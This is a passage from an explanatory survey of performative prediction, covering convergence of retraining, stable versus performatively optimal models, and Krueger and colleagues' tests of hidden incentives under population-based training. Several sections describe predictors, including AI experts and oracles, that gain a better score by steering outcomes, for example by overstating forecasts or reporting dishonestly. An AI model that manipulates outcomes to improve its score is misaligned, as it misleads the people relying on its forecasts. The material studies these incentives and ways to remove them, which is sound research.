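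The stable signal can also change over time. If it alternates between 12 thousand in summer and 8 thousand in winter, and the developers retrain every half-year with b = 0.5, the forecasts settle into a cycle of 18.7 thousand each summer and 21.3 thousand each winter. The actual crowds are 21.3 thousand in summer and 18.7 thousand in winter, because each forecast comes from the previous half-year's counts. The starting forecast still stops mattering after a few rounds, as Hardt proves for changing conditions in general, provided the feedback stays below a fixed limit under 1.

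### The stability theorem

Most models have many parameters, and many use a loss other than squared error. Perdomo and colleagues therefore replace the single number b with three quantities, one for the world's response and two for the loss.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can shift, in earth mover's distance, for each unit of change in the model's parameters. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the smallest average distance you must carry the earth to turn one pile into the other. In the market example, raising the forecast by a thousand shifts the counts by b thousand, so ε is the absolute value of b.

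Strong convexity requires that, for every data point, the loss as a function of the parameters curves upward at least as much as a parabola with curvature γ. Such a loss has a single lowest point, and its slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from that point. If the loss were nearly flat around its minimum, a small change in the data could move the best model a long way.

Joint smoothness sets an upper limit, L (β in Perdomo and colleagues), on how much the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters can change when either the parameters or a data point moves by one unit. A small shift in the records therefore has a limited effect on the slope used to fit the model.

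Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ / L, exactly one stable model exists and repeated risk minimization converges to it from any starting model. After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εL / γ)ᵗ times the original distance.

The proof compares what happens after two different deployments. Take any two models θ and θ′, and let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the models that retraining produces from their data. Leaving aside models at the edge of the allowed range, the argument has four steps:

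1. G(θ′) is the best model for the data from D(θ′), so the average slope of the loss at G(θ′) is zero on those data.
2. The data from D(θ) lie at most ε × |θ − θ′| away from the data from D(θ′). On D(θ), the average slope at G(θ′) is therefore at most L × ε × |θ − θ′|.
3. The lowest point on D(θ) is G(θ). By strong convexity, the slope at G(θ′) is at least γ times the distance between G(θ) and G(θ′).
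4. Putting the two limits together gives |G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εL / γ) × |θ − θ′|.

If εL / γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning that each round shrinks the distance between any two starting models by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining then converges to the same fixed point from any starting model.

The calculation holds in the market example. The squared error has a curvature of 2, and its slope changes by 2 for each unit that the count changes, so γ = L = 2 and the condition becomes ε < 1. Retraining turns forecasts of 10 and 20 into 15 and 20, which halves the distance between them, from 10 to 5. The proof's method gives the same result. The forecast of 10 produces data with an average of 15, so the slope at 20 is 2 × (20 − 15) = 10, and dividing by the curvature of 2 gives 5, the distance between the retrained forecasts.

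Perdomo and colleagues also give a formula for the number of rounds that guarantees the model is within a chosen distance of the stable point. For a distance of a thousand in the market, the formula gives 5 rounds at b = 0.5 and 45 at b = 0.9, while the market actually takes 4 and 43.

The theorem assumes that each round reveals the whole distribution, but a season at the market has only about a dozen weeks. If weekly counts typically vary by 2 thousand, the average of twelve weeks is typically off by about 0.6 thousand. The forecasts therefore keep varying around 20 thousand, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 thousand. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for larger models. With enough data in every round, and with ε below half the original limit, retraining very probably reaches a small region around the stable point and stays there. The amount of data their proof requires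 grows exponentially with the number of quantities in each record, so the result offers little practical assurance for models with many inputs.

### When the conditions fail

Perdomo and colleagues show with small counterexamples that none of the conditions can simply be dropped. In the first, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. A forecast of 0 leads to an outcome of 1, and a forecast of 1 leads to an outcome of 0, so retraining alternates between the two forecasts. No forecast is stable. The argument from the 1950s does not apply here because it requires a continuous response, and this one jumps at one half.

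Abrupt responses are common in practice because institutions often act when a forecast crosses a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. It cites data from Wisconsin public schools in which the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. Two students with almost the same forecast can therefore have quite different chances of graduating, so no finite ε describes the response.

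Even with a smooth and very weak response, a loss without strong convexity can prevent convergence. In the second counterexample, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is Lyθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, which moves the lowest loss to 1. Retraining keeps jumping between −1 and 1, however small ε is, because a straight-line loss is always lowest at one end of the range.

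A loss with a sharp corner causes a similar failure. Perdomo and colleagues construct one that is strongly convex but not smooth, with the same response y = εθ, and retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε). The last counterexample uses squared error and an outcome of 1 + εθ, which is the market with s = 1 and no random variation. At ε = 1 there is no stable point. When ε is above 1, a stable point exists, but retraining moves away from it in ever larger steps.

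A stable point may exist even when retraining can't be relied on to find it. If the allowed models form a closed and bounded set, the loss is convex and continuous, and the distribution map is ε-sensitive for any finite ε, then at least one model is stable. A stable model can still be inaccurate. Suppose the market has b = 1 but its rules forbid forecasts above 60 thousand. If the published forecast is 60 thousand, 70 thousand people come. The closest allowed forecast is still 60 thousand, so it is stable even though it is always 10 thousand too low.

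The condition ε < γ / L is therefore the best possible for the whole class of problems, but a particular system may converge even when ε is well above γ / L, as in the simulation in the same paper.

### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. They used records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Each record had ten features, and the simulated applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. The bank used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability.

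The applicants wanted a low predicted risk of default, but changing a feature carried a penalty that grew with the square of the change. Their best response was to shift each changeable feature by ε times the weight the bank's model gave it, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk. These shifts did not change who defaulted. The bank then retrained on the altered features, the applicants responded to the new weights, and the cycle repeated.

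Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small but did not converge when ε was large. In a version with only two features, the researchers plotted the models and saw them oscillate when ε was large.

The strong convexity was 1,000 / 18,357, or about 0.054, and the joint smoothness was at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε up to about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 met this condition. The researchers also tried repeated gradient descent, in which the bank makes one small adjustment per round instead of fitting a new model. This also converged for small ε, though none of the tested values met the corresponding condition. A lender who found the condition violated would therefore not know whether retraining would fail.

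This simulation used real records but an invented response. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. Collecting one would require deploying many different models and measuring the effect of each. Most experiments in the field therefore combine real records with an assumed response. They can show that the mathematics works as expected and that its limits are conservative, but not how strongly actual borrowers react.

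### Late and early responses

The basic theory assumes that the population finishes responding to a model before the next round. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this may take hours for drivers with a navigation service and years for loan applicants. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, allow for slow responses with a transition map, which determines the new distribution from the deployed model and the previous distribution. A model and a distribution are then stable together if the distribution stops changing while the model stays in place and the model is the best one for that distribution. Retraining converges to such a pair if the transition map meets a sensitivity condition similar to the original one. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses the same set-up and also defines retraining for developers who see only a sample of the data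 each round.

Memory of this kind may change only the speed of convergence. Suppose that each season half of the market's attendance adjusts to the new forecast and the other half stays as it was. The forecasts then run 10, 12.5 and 14.4 thousand and still approach 20 thousand, but the gap shrinks by a quarter each season instead of a half. With b = −1, the same slow adjustment helps. The first forecast of 10 thousand brings 5 thousand people instead of none, and the market reaches its stable forecast after one retraining.

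Memory can also add to the feedback, which moves the end point. In the market where forecasts create a habit, each thousand people in the forecast brings 500 people in the same week and, if the market keeps publishing the figure, 200 more through habit. The combined feedback strength is 0.7, so the stable forecast rises from 20 thousand to 10 / 0.3, or about 33 thousand.

People may also anticipate retraining and respond to it early. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) studies people who change their own data to get a better result from a model. At level 1, people respond to the deployed model. At level 2, they assume that everyone else is at level 1, work out the model that retraining would then produce, and respond to it. At each higher level, people look one step further ahead.

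The market's traders could similarly stock for the forecast they expect next. After seeing a forecast of 10, they expect 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 next, and 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 17.5 thousand people come. The forecasts run 10, 17.5, 19.4, so each retraining moves the forecast as far as two would otherwise. Zhu and colleagues prove the general version. With people at level k, each round multiplies the gap by (εL / γ)ᵏ, and with a mixed population, it multiplies the gap by the average of the members' factors. The stable model and the condition ε < γ / L stay the same. Nobody gains in the long run from thinking further ahead than the others, though people who coordinate their changes may be able to move the model to a point they prefer.

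### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is usually not convex in its parameters, so the original theorem does not cover it. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead uses strong convexity in the predictions, which squared error satisfies even when a complicated network produces them. The paper also assumes that the data depend on a model only through its predictions. This assumption is both more convenient and more realistic, since borrowers and drivers rarely know a model's parameters.

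Their condition for convergence is √(Cε) × M / γ < 1. Here M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, γ is the loss's strong convexity in the prediction, and C limits how much deployment can change the mix of cases. The sensitivity ε now limits the chi-squared divergence between distributions, a stricter measure than the earth mover's distance. The divergence is infinite if one model leads to outcomes that never occur under another. If the market drew 10 + 0.5 × forecast every week, with no random variation, forecasts of 10 and 11 would never produce the same count, and this theorem would not apply.

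The guarantee is also weaker for most actual networks. Retraining converges to one set of stable predictions if averaging the predictions of any two allowed models always gives the predictions of another allowed model. Networks of a fixed size generally lack this property, and for them Mofakhami and colleagues prove convergence only to a small region around a stable model. They tested the approach on real data, simulating how people whom the model rejects try again with some of their features redrawn at random.

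### Reusing older records

Repeated risk minimization trains only on the latest round of data. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked whether keeping older data would help. They first proved that the known convergence guarantees cannot be improved in general without older data, because some problems converge no faster than those guarantees. This holds in both the original setting and a modified version of the neural-network setting. The modified version removes the constant C, so the condition becomes √ε × M / γ < 1. Training on an equal mix of the last two rounds then raises the limit on √ε × M / γ from 1 to about 1.155, under a slightly stricter assumption about the response.

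They also simulated a lender whose rejected applicants redraw some of their features, and measured how much each deployed model's loss changed when people responded. Using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved this change in the early rounds, and some of the benefit remained after 50 rounds. Longer histories helped less and less, while the time and memory needed grew in proportion to the length of the history.

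At the market, the benefit of averaging two seasons' counts depends on the sign of the feedback. With b = −1, the first two counts are 0 and 10 thousand, so the third forecast is their average, 5. The next forecasts are 7.5, 3.75 and 4.4, and they eventually settle at 5 instead of alternating forever. Averaging two seasons makes retraining converge for any b between −2 and 1, but not for b = 1. At b = 0.5 it slows convergence, because the older counts come from a season with a lower forecast, so the third forecast is 16.25 instead of 17.5.

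Farina and Perdomo study retraining on the data from every round, without assuming anything about how the world responds. They relax stability to allow mixtures of models, from which developers choose one at random each time. A mixture is stable if its average loss is no higher than the loss any single model would have had on the same combined data. In the abrupt example above, the developers can forecast slightly below 0.5 half the time and slightly above it the rest of the time. The outcomes are then half ones and half zeros, and no single forecast would have done better on them.

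The proof uses regret, which is the total loss of the models a method has deployed minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. In a no-regret method, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of all the models such a method has deployed so far is stable to within that average regret. Gradient descent and retraining on all past data are both no-regret methods under standard conditions. Allowing mixtures also avoids the need to find a single stable model, which Farina and Perdomo report is PPAD-hard in general when εL / γ is well above 1. No efficient method is known for PPAD-hard problems.

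Forecasts can keep changing even when their mixture is close to stable. If the developers in the market example with b = 1 average the counts from every season since the first forecast, the forecasts run 10, 20, 25, 28.3 thousand and so on. The increases are 10 thousand, then a half, a third and a quarter of that. They add up without limit, so the forecasts and the crowd at the market keep growing. Each forecast is 10 thousand too low, which gives an average squared error of 100, apart from the random variation between weeks. The counts become so spread out that the best single forecast in hindsight would do hardly any better, and its advantage shrinks towards zero. The mixture therefore comes ever closer to meeting the definition of stability.

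## Performative optimality and why it rewards influence

Retraining compares models on data that only one of them produced. Developers could instead score each model on the data that it would produce itself. Perdomo and colleagues call the average loss of a model on its own data its performative risk:

PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Market developers are looking for this optimum when they publish several figures for a few weeks each and keep the one with the smallest average error.

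In the original market they would find the stable forecast. A forecast of F has a performative risk of (10 + 0.5F − F)² + v, which is lowest at F = 20. The optimal and stable forecasts are the same here because the variance v is the same whatever the market publishes, so a forecast can reduce its error only by matching the average crowd. The two differ if forecasts also affect how predictable the crowd is.

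An optimum can also exist where no stable model does. In the earlier example where the outcome drops from 1 to 0 once the forecast reaches 0.5, the optimal forecast is 0.5, because it is always wrong by 0.5 and every other forecast is wrong by more.

### Overstating the crowd to make it steadier

Suppose that a high forecast also makes attendance steadier. Coach companies that see a high figure might run a regular service, for example, and their passengers come in any weather. For forecasts below 50, let

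variance = 100 − 2 × forecast,

with the average crowd still 10 + 0.5 × forecast. The expected squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the average crowd, plus the variance.

| Forecast | Average crowd | Squared gap | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 80 | 105 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 22 | 21 | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| 24 | 22 | 4 | 52 | 56 |
| 26 | 23 | 9 | 48 | 57 |
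| 28 | 24 | 16 | 44 | 60 |

Retraining still ends at 20, because it depends on the average count and not the variance. The optimum is 24, which overstates the crowd by 2 thousand. This adds 4 to the squared error, but the variance is 8 lower than with a forecast of 20. The optimum is not stable, because developers who retrained on its data would find that 22 fits better, and further retraining would bring the forecast back to 20.

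If the variance were 20 + 2 × forecast, the optimal forecast would understate the crowd instead. It would be 16 thousand, and 18 thousand people would come.

These variance rules are invented, but a yes-or-no event with probability q always has a variance of q(1 − q), which is highest at one half and falls to zero at 0 and 1. A forecast that pushes the event towards certainty therefore makes it easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 50% leaves the chance of heads at 70%, and every 10 points added to the forecast add 2 points to the chance. The stable forecast is 75%, which equals the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time.

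### The fitting term and the influence term

A small change to a model alters its performative risk in two ways, because the model both produces the data and is scored on them. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, write the derivative as

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)].

Here z is a data point from D(θ), ℓ is the loss, p(z; θ) is the probability density of z when the developers deploy θ, and E is the average over the data. The first term is the effect of changing the model while the data stay the same, and the second is the effect of changing the data while the scored model stays the same. The second term multiplies each data point's loss by the rate at which that point becomes more likely, so it is negative when changing the model makes low-loss outcomes more common.

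For a forecast of F in the market with steadier crowds, the fitting term is F − 20 and the influence term is 8 − 0.5F. At 20 they are 0 and −2, so a slightly higher forecast would have a lower error. At 24 they are 4 and −4, which cancel, so the error is at its minimum. Half of the −4 comes from the crowd growing towards the forecast, and half from the lower variance.

Retraining uses fixed records, so it drops the influence term and brings only the fitting term to zero. A within-episode cut also drops the influence term, but it may fit the model to different data. For example, a counterfactual oracle would forecast 10 here.

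Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing performative risk "learning" and "steering". Learning means fitting current conditions better, and steering means moving the data to where the loss is lower. Suppose the market changes its forecast from 20 to 24. On the existing records, the error rises from 60 to 76. The new forecast then changes the crowd, which lowers the error by 20, to 56. The change is worse in terms of learning and reduces the total error only through steering.

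A detail of the training procedure can determine whether training includes the influence term. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider a predictor that is adjusted after each outcome. If the procedure treats the outcome as a constant, the predictor moves towards stable forecasts. Programmers can enforce this with a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a number unchanged but makes training ignore how it depends on the model. If the procedure instead estimates how the expected score varies with the forecast, the predictor moves towards the optimum. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, policy gradients and Q-learning, would have this effect. In this setting, Q-learning would try random forecasts, learn the average score of each and choose the forecast with the highest average.

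Some methods are designed to restore the influence term. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts retraining with performative gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the performative risk. Choosing among trained models by their accuracy in deployment can also restore the term, even if no training run includes it.

### How far apart the two points can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any stable model and any optimum is at most

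2Kε / γ.

As in the theorem on the convergence of retraining, ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model and γ is the strong convexity of the loss. K is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the data. The bound does not require retraining to converge. Its proof compares the two models, a distance d apart:

1. On the stable model's data, the stable model is the best one. By strong convexity, the optimum's loss on those data is higher by at least (γ/2)d².
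2. The optimum's own data differ from the stable model's by at most εd, so moving to its own data can lower the optimum's loss by at most Kεd.
3. The optimum's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so the saving in step 2 must cover the excess in step 1. Therefore (γ/2)d² ≤ Kεd, which gives the bound.

The two points are close if the data respond weakly and the loss is not too steep, but squared error is steep for large errors. If forecasts and counts at the market can lie anywhere between 0 and 50 thousand, K is 100. With γ = 2 and ε at least 0.5, the bound is at least 50 thousand, the whole range, while the actual gap is 4 thousand. Miller and colleagues point out that K is large enough in many settings to make the bound uninformative.

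More careful retraining would not close the gap. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) studies the same gap for models designed to tolerate errors in the estimated data distribution, and calls it "irreducible" because it is a property of the problem, not the algorithm.

### Stable models with the highest risk

Miller and colleagues show that a stable model can even have the highest performative risk of all. In the simplest version of their example, the model is a single number θ, every data point equals εθ, and the loss is −Lθz + (γ/2)θ². Substituting εθ for z gives

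PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εL)θ².

The model θ = 0 is stable. If ε is above γ/(2L), the bracket is negative, so every other model has a lower performative risk. Retraining converges to θ = 0 whenever ε is below γ/L, so when ε is between these two limits, retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

For example, suppose L and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75. A model of 1 has a performative risk of −0.25. Retraining on the data it produces gives a model of 0.75, with a performative risk of −0.14, and retraining again gives 0.56, with −0.08. Each new model fits the previous round's data better than the model it replaces, but has a higher performative risk.

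This loss behaves more like a negative profit than a measure of forecasting error. The profit grows when the model and the data are both large and have the same sign. Another of their examples uses squared error. The average outcome always equals the prediction, but the spread of outcomes grows in proportion to the prediction. Every model is then stable, because each prediction comes true on average. The optimum is to predict zero, which makes every outcome exactly zero. If attendance at a market responded to forecasts in this way, a forecast of zero visitors would be perfectly accurate.

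### Finding the optimum

Developers can retrain using only data from the current model. To find the optimum, they also need to know how the data would change under other models, so they must either deploy some of those models or predict their effects on the data. The search is much easier if the performative risk is convex, meaning its graph is shaped like a single bowl, because developers can then try small changes and keep the ones that lower the risk.

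Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex and smooth, as in the retraining theorem. The sensitivity ε must be at most γ/(2L), half the limit for retraining. The last condition, mixture dominance, compares two ways of blending models A and B. Developers could deploy one model with parameters between those of A and B, or use A for some cases and B for the rest. Any fixed model's average loss must be no higher on data from the first blend than on data from the second.

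The performative risk can be convex however strong the feedback ε is, if deployment shifts or stretches the data in proportion to the model's parameters. In the original market with b = −1, for example, retraining never settles, but the performative risk is (10 − 2F)² + v, which is convex with its minimum at F = 5.

For cases where deployment only shifts the data, they propose a method with two stages:

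1. Deploy many randomly chosen models and use regression to estimate how each parameter shifts the data. Then set all the parameters to zero and collect data without the shift.
2. Use these estimates to simulate the data that any model would produce, and choose the model with the lowest simulated loss.

The market could learn s and b this way by publishing a range of forecasts. But the method assumes that forecasts don't affect the variance, so it would return 20 in the market with steadier crowds. To find 24, the developers would also have to estimate how forecasts affect the variance.

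Miller and colleagues tested the two-stage method on the simulated lender from the original work on retraining. The method converged after a few thousand samples, while one that relied on small trial changes had not fully converged after a million. When applicants responded weakly, both methods produced more accurate models than retraining did. At ε = 100, far above the limit for guaranteed convexity, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy. This was a favourable test because the simulated applicants shifted their features in proportion to the bank's weights, exactly as the method assumes.

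If the performative risk is not convex, small changes may lead to a poor local minimum, so developers have to explore more widely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that reduce this exploration by using all the data from each deployment, not just the deployed model's loss. Even so, every trial forecast affects the crowd, and developers cannot confirm from one model's data alone that they have found the optimum.

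### Which target to want

Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the optimum typically more desirable because it has the lowest possible loss. Developers who seek it can also pursue aims other than accuracy. Miller and colleagues give the example of a lender that wants both accurate forecasts and a low default rate, so it adds a penalty on defaults to the loss. The penalty has no effect on retraining, but it is taken into account when the lender minimizes the performative risk.

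Suppose the developers of the original market's predictor use such a penalty to prevent overcrowding, adding the squared difference between the count and a target of 15 thousand to the loss. Retraining still ends at a forecast of 20 thousand. The new optimum is a forecast of 15 thousand, which brings 17.5 thousand people. The market is less crowded, but a trader who believes the forecast brings too little stock.

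The main argument for stability is that it avoids misleading forecasts of this kind. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study an expert, human or AI, who reports probabilities and receives a score. They call a report honest if it matches what the expert expects to happen after making it. With a strictly proper scoring rule, the honest reports are exactly the stable ones. The report with the highest expected score is generally not honest, even when the world responds only weakly to the report. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and random linear responses, the average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

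Better scoring rules solve only part of the problem. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs rules for yes-or-no forecasts that discourage experts from manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some rules can bring the best yes-or-no report arbitrarily close to honesty if there is a known limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. These rules are impractical because the penalty for a given error varies enormously from one probability to another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty for every response of a given strength.

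Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring a forecast by its estimated difference from the distribution it brings about, instead of its difference from each outcome. At the market, developers could compare the forecast with the average crowd and leave out the variance, which would make the best forecast 20 instead of 24. This score removes the reward for making the crowd steadier but not the reward for making it bigger, so it does not cut influence within an episode.

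They also consider separate forecasts for each possible response, such as attendance if traders bring little stock and attendance if they bring a lot. If forecasts affect attendance only through the stock, and nothing else influences both stock and attendance, publishing these forecasts does not change whether they are correct.

Treutlein and Hudson give another reason to prefer stability, which applies when any of several forecasts would come true if made. A procedure that seeks the optimum favours the forecasts with the best score, whereas one with a stop-gradient does not choose between them on that basis. But stability is not necessarily safe. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which a published 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each prove correct. Repeated retraining ends at 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above. Minimising squared error would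 not favour the safer forecast either, since the error is equally low at 10% and 90%. Treutlein and Hudson think the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence.

### Accurate forecasts of an undesirable outcome

The calibrated forecasts in Perdomo's (2025) *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* are an example that tests both targets. When a calibrated predictor gives events a 70% chance, they happen 70% of the time. Perdomo proves that developers can efficiently find predictors that are calibrated overall and within many chosen groups, however abruptly outcomes respond to the forecasts. The proof assumes that outcomes stay within a fixed range and that forecasts do not change the cases' features. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, these predictors are also stable relative to the models used in the calibration checks.

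But they can be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, every case looks the same. The chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. A predictor that switches at random between 50% and a figure just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, because the event happens about half the time. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here. A forecast of 0% or 100% has an error of only 0.01, because it makes the outcome almost certain. Perdomo concludes that accurate forecasting is not enough, and that a good predictor must steer the data.

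The example shows the problem with settling for stability, but it also shows why low loss is a poor reason to influence outcomes. If the event is a student's graduation, a forecast of 0% leaves the student with a 1% chance and a forecast of 100% with a 99% chance. Both forecasts have the same expected squared error. Perdomo suggests that developers may need to rethink the goals of prediction and build them into the loss. They could then favour graduation explicitly, but they would be accepting that the forecast is partly meant to change the student's future.

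The stable forecast also influences the student's future. It holds the chance of graduating at about 50% when another forecast would raise it to 99%. The example depends on feedback so strong that the chance rises almost point for point with the forecast. Every possible forecast is therefore within one percentage point of the chance it produces, so calibration is almost no help in choosing which one to publish, and someone has to decide which outcome is better.

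## How selection between training rounds can reward influence again

In the market with steadier crowds, retraining on past records settles on a forecast of 20 thousand visitors, although a forecast of 24 thousand would have a smaller error. Retraining gives the predictor no credit for making attendance steadier. Developers can reintroduce that credit by comparing predictors on how well they did after deployment.

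Suppose the developers supply forecasts to many towns whose markets all respond this way. The early forecasts were too low everywhere, so the developers have the predictor add a fixed number of visitors, *a*, to the average count before publishing. The next forecast is then 10 + 0.5 × last forecast + *a*, and repeated retraining settles at 20 + 2*a*. The developers try a different value of *a* in each group of towns, wait for the forecasts to settle, and compare the errors.

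| Adjustment a | Settled forecast | Average crowd | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 22 | 21 | 57 |
| 2 | 24 | 22 | 56 |
| 3 | 26 | 23 | 57 |

They keep an adjustment of 2 thousand, which makes the forecast 24 thousand, and they may never learn that this forecast steadies the crowd. In each town they still fit the predictor to old counts, which its next forecast cannot change, but they choose the adjustment by comparing counts that the forecasts did change. Retraining does not undo the choice, because a forecast of 24 thousand brings 22 thousand people on average, and the adjustment then raises the next forecast to 24 thousand again.

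Without a lasting setting, the effect would fade, because ordinary retraining brings a forecast of 24 back towards 20.

Whether selection rewards influence also depends on the amount of data. Weekly attendance varies so much here that, if the counts are normally distributed, a forecast of 24 would beat a forecast of 20 in only about 55% of twelve-week comparisons. If a thousand towns used each forecast for twelve weeks, the forecast of 24 would almost always win, so a large platform could select for influence this weak even though a single market hardly could.

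Developers make similar choices when they save checkpoints, which are versions of a model from different points in training, and keep the one that is most accurate in use. A company does the same when it drops the less accurate of two forecasting products. Bengio and colleagues' ban on consequence-dependent training signals covers all these choices, including those people make by hand.

### The span over which training gives credit

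Carlsmith distinguishes the episode that designers pick from the span of time to which training responds, which helps locate the problem. That span includes next week, for example, if training would penalise a model for ignoring what happens then. Whether it would depends on details of the algorithm, and Carlsmith recommends checking by experiment.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on what trained models might come to pursue, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. An episode can therefore be shorter or longer than a conversation. If developers reward a model for doing a task and then separately for finding mistakes in its own work, one conversation contains two episodes. If they reward the combined result of many conversations, those conversations form a single episode.

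By this definition, the market's developers lengthen the episode when they compare predictors by average error over a season, because all of the season's forecasts then share one result. A forecast can improve that result in its own week, as in the market with steadier crowds, or in later weeks. Suppose the coach companies need a week to arrange their regular service, so that a high forecast this week makes next week's attendance steadier. A season-long comparison would reward this effect, but scoring each forecast only on its own week would not.

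### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues studied this delayed influence. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour, and eschews it otherwise.

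Their example of a hidden incentive comes from ordinary machine learning. A model would score better on a test if it had memorised the answers, so the incentive to memorise them is present. Developers usually hide it by keeping the test questions out of training. At the market, the incentive to forecast 24 is likewise present from the start, but retraining hides it until tuning on deployed error reveals it.

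A learner may fail to pursue an incentive even when it is revealed, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests simple enough that they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of software.

### Two tests with a delayed reward

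In both tests, the researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training, which works as follows:

1. Many learners train side by side for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. The procedure ranks them by performance.
3. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth.
4. It makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, and the learners resume training.

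Ordinary training is the inner loop and ranking is the outer loop. Copying a learner passes on its parameters as well as its settings, so anything it has learned can spread through the population.

In the supervised test, the learner forecasts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast of either is zero. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the variance of the other falls to zero in the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's whole variance one step later. This reduces total error over time if that variance is above 0.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts more error now to reduce error later.

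In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self, so its reward depends on both its current action and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects receives −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates receives 0. The inner loop counts only the immediate reward, so the agent should defect. Cooperation is the failure here, despite its name, because the agent gives up immediate reward to improve its later conditions.

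Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training, large populations often failed, although the researchers had not changed the loss or the rewards. Failures were more common with more learners and shorter intervals between copying steps. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well through its influence, and short intervals give the procedure more chances to copy it.

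### Failures without a longer view

The obvious explanation is that the outer loop looks further ahead than the inner loop. But population-based training also failed with an interval of one step, when the ranking used only the immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues explain how this can happen with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0:

1. One agent switches to defecting and earns 0.5. The procedure copies it over one of the others.
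2. The copy takes over a place where the last action was to cooperate, so it earns 0.5 by defecting. The original defector now follows its own defection and earns −0.5.
3. The procedure replaces the original with a copy of the copy. One defector has replaced another, so defection has not spread.

Under the same rules, both defectors score −0.5 in the next step, and copies of the cooperators replace them over the following steps. Defecting raises an agent's score at first but soon leaves it in a situation where it scores badly. The ranking uses scores from only one step, but each score partly reflects what agents with the same policy did earlier.

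The researchers ran two further experiments to separate the effect of this correlation from that of a longer time horizon. In one, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over each interval. This loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer horizon can cause failure by itself.

The other experiment used Q-learning with no outer loop. The agent counted only immediate rewards. It chose a random action in 10% of steps and the action with the higher estimated reward in the rest. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. This failure still appeared in some runs that lasted 50,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000.

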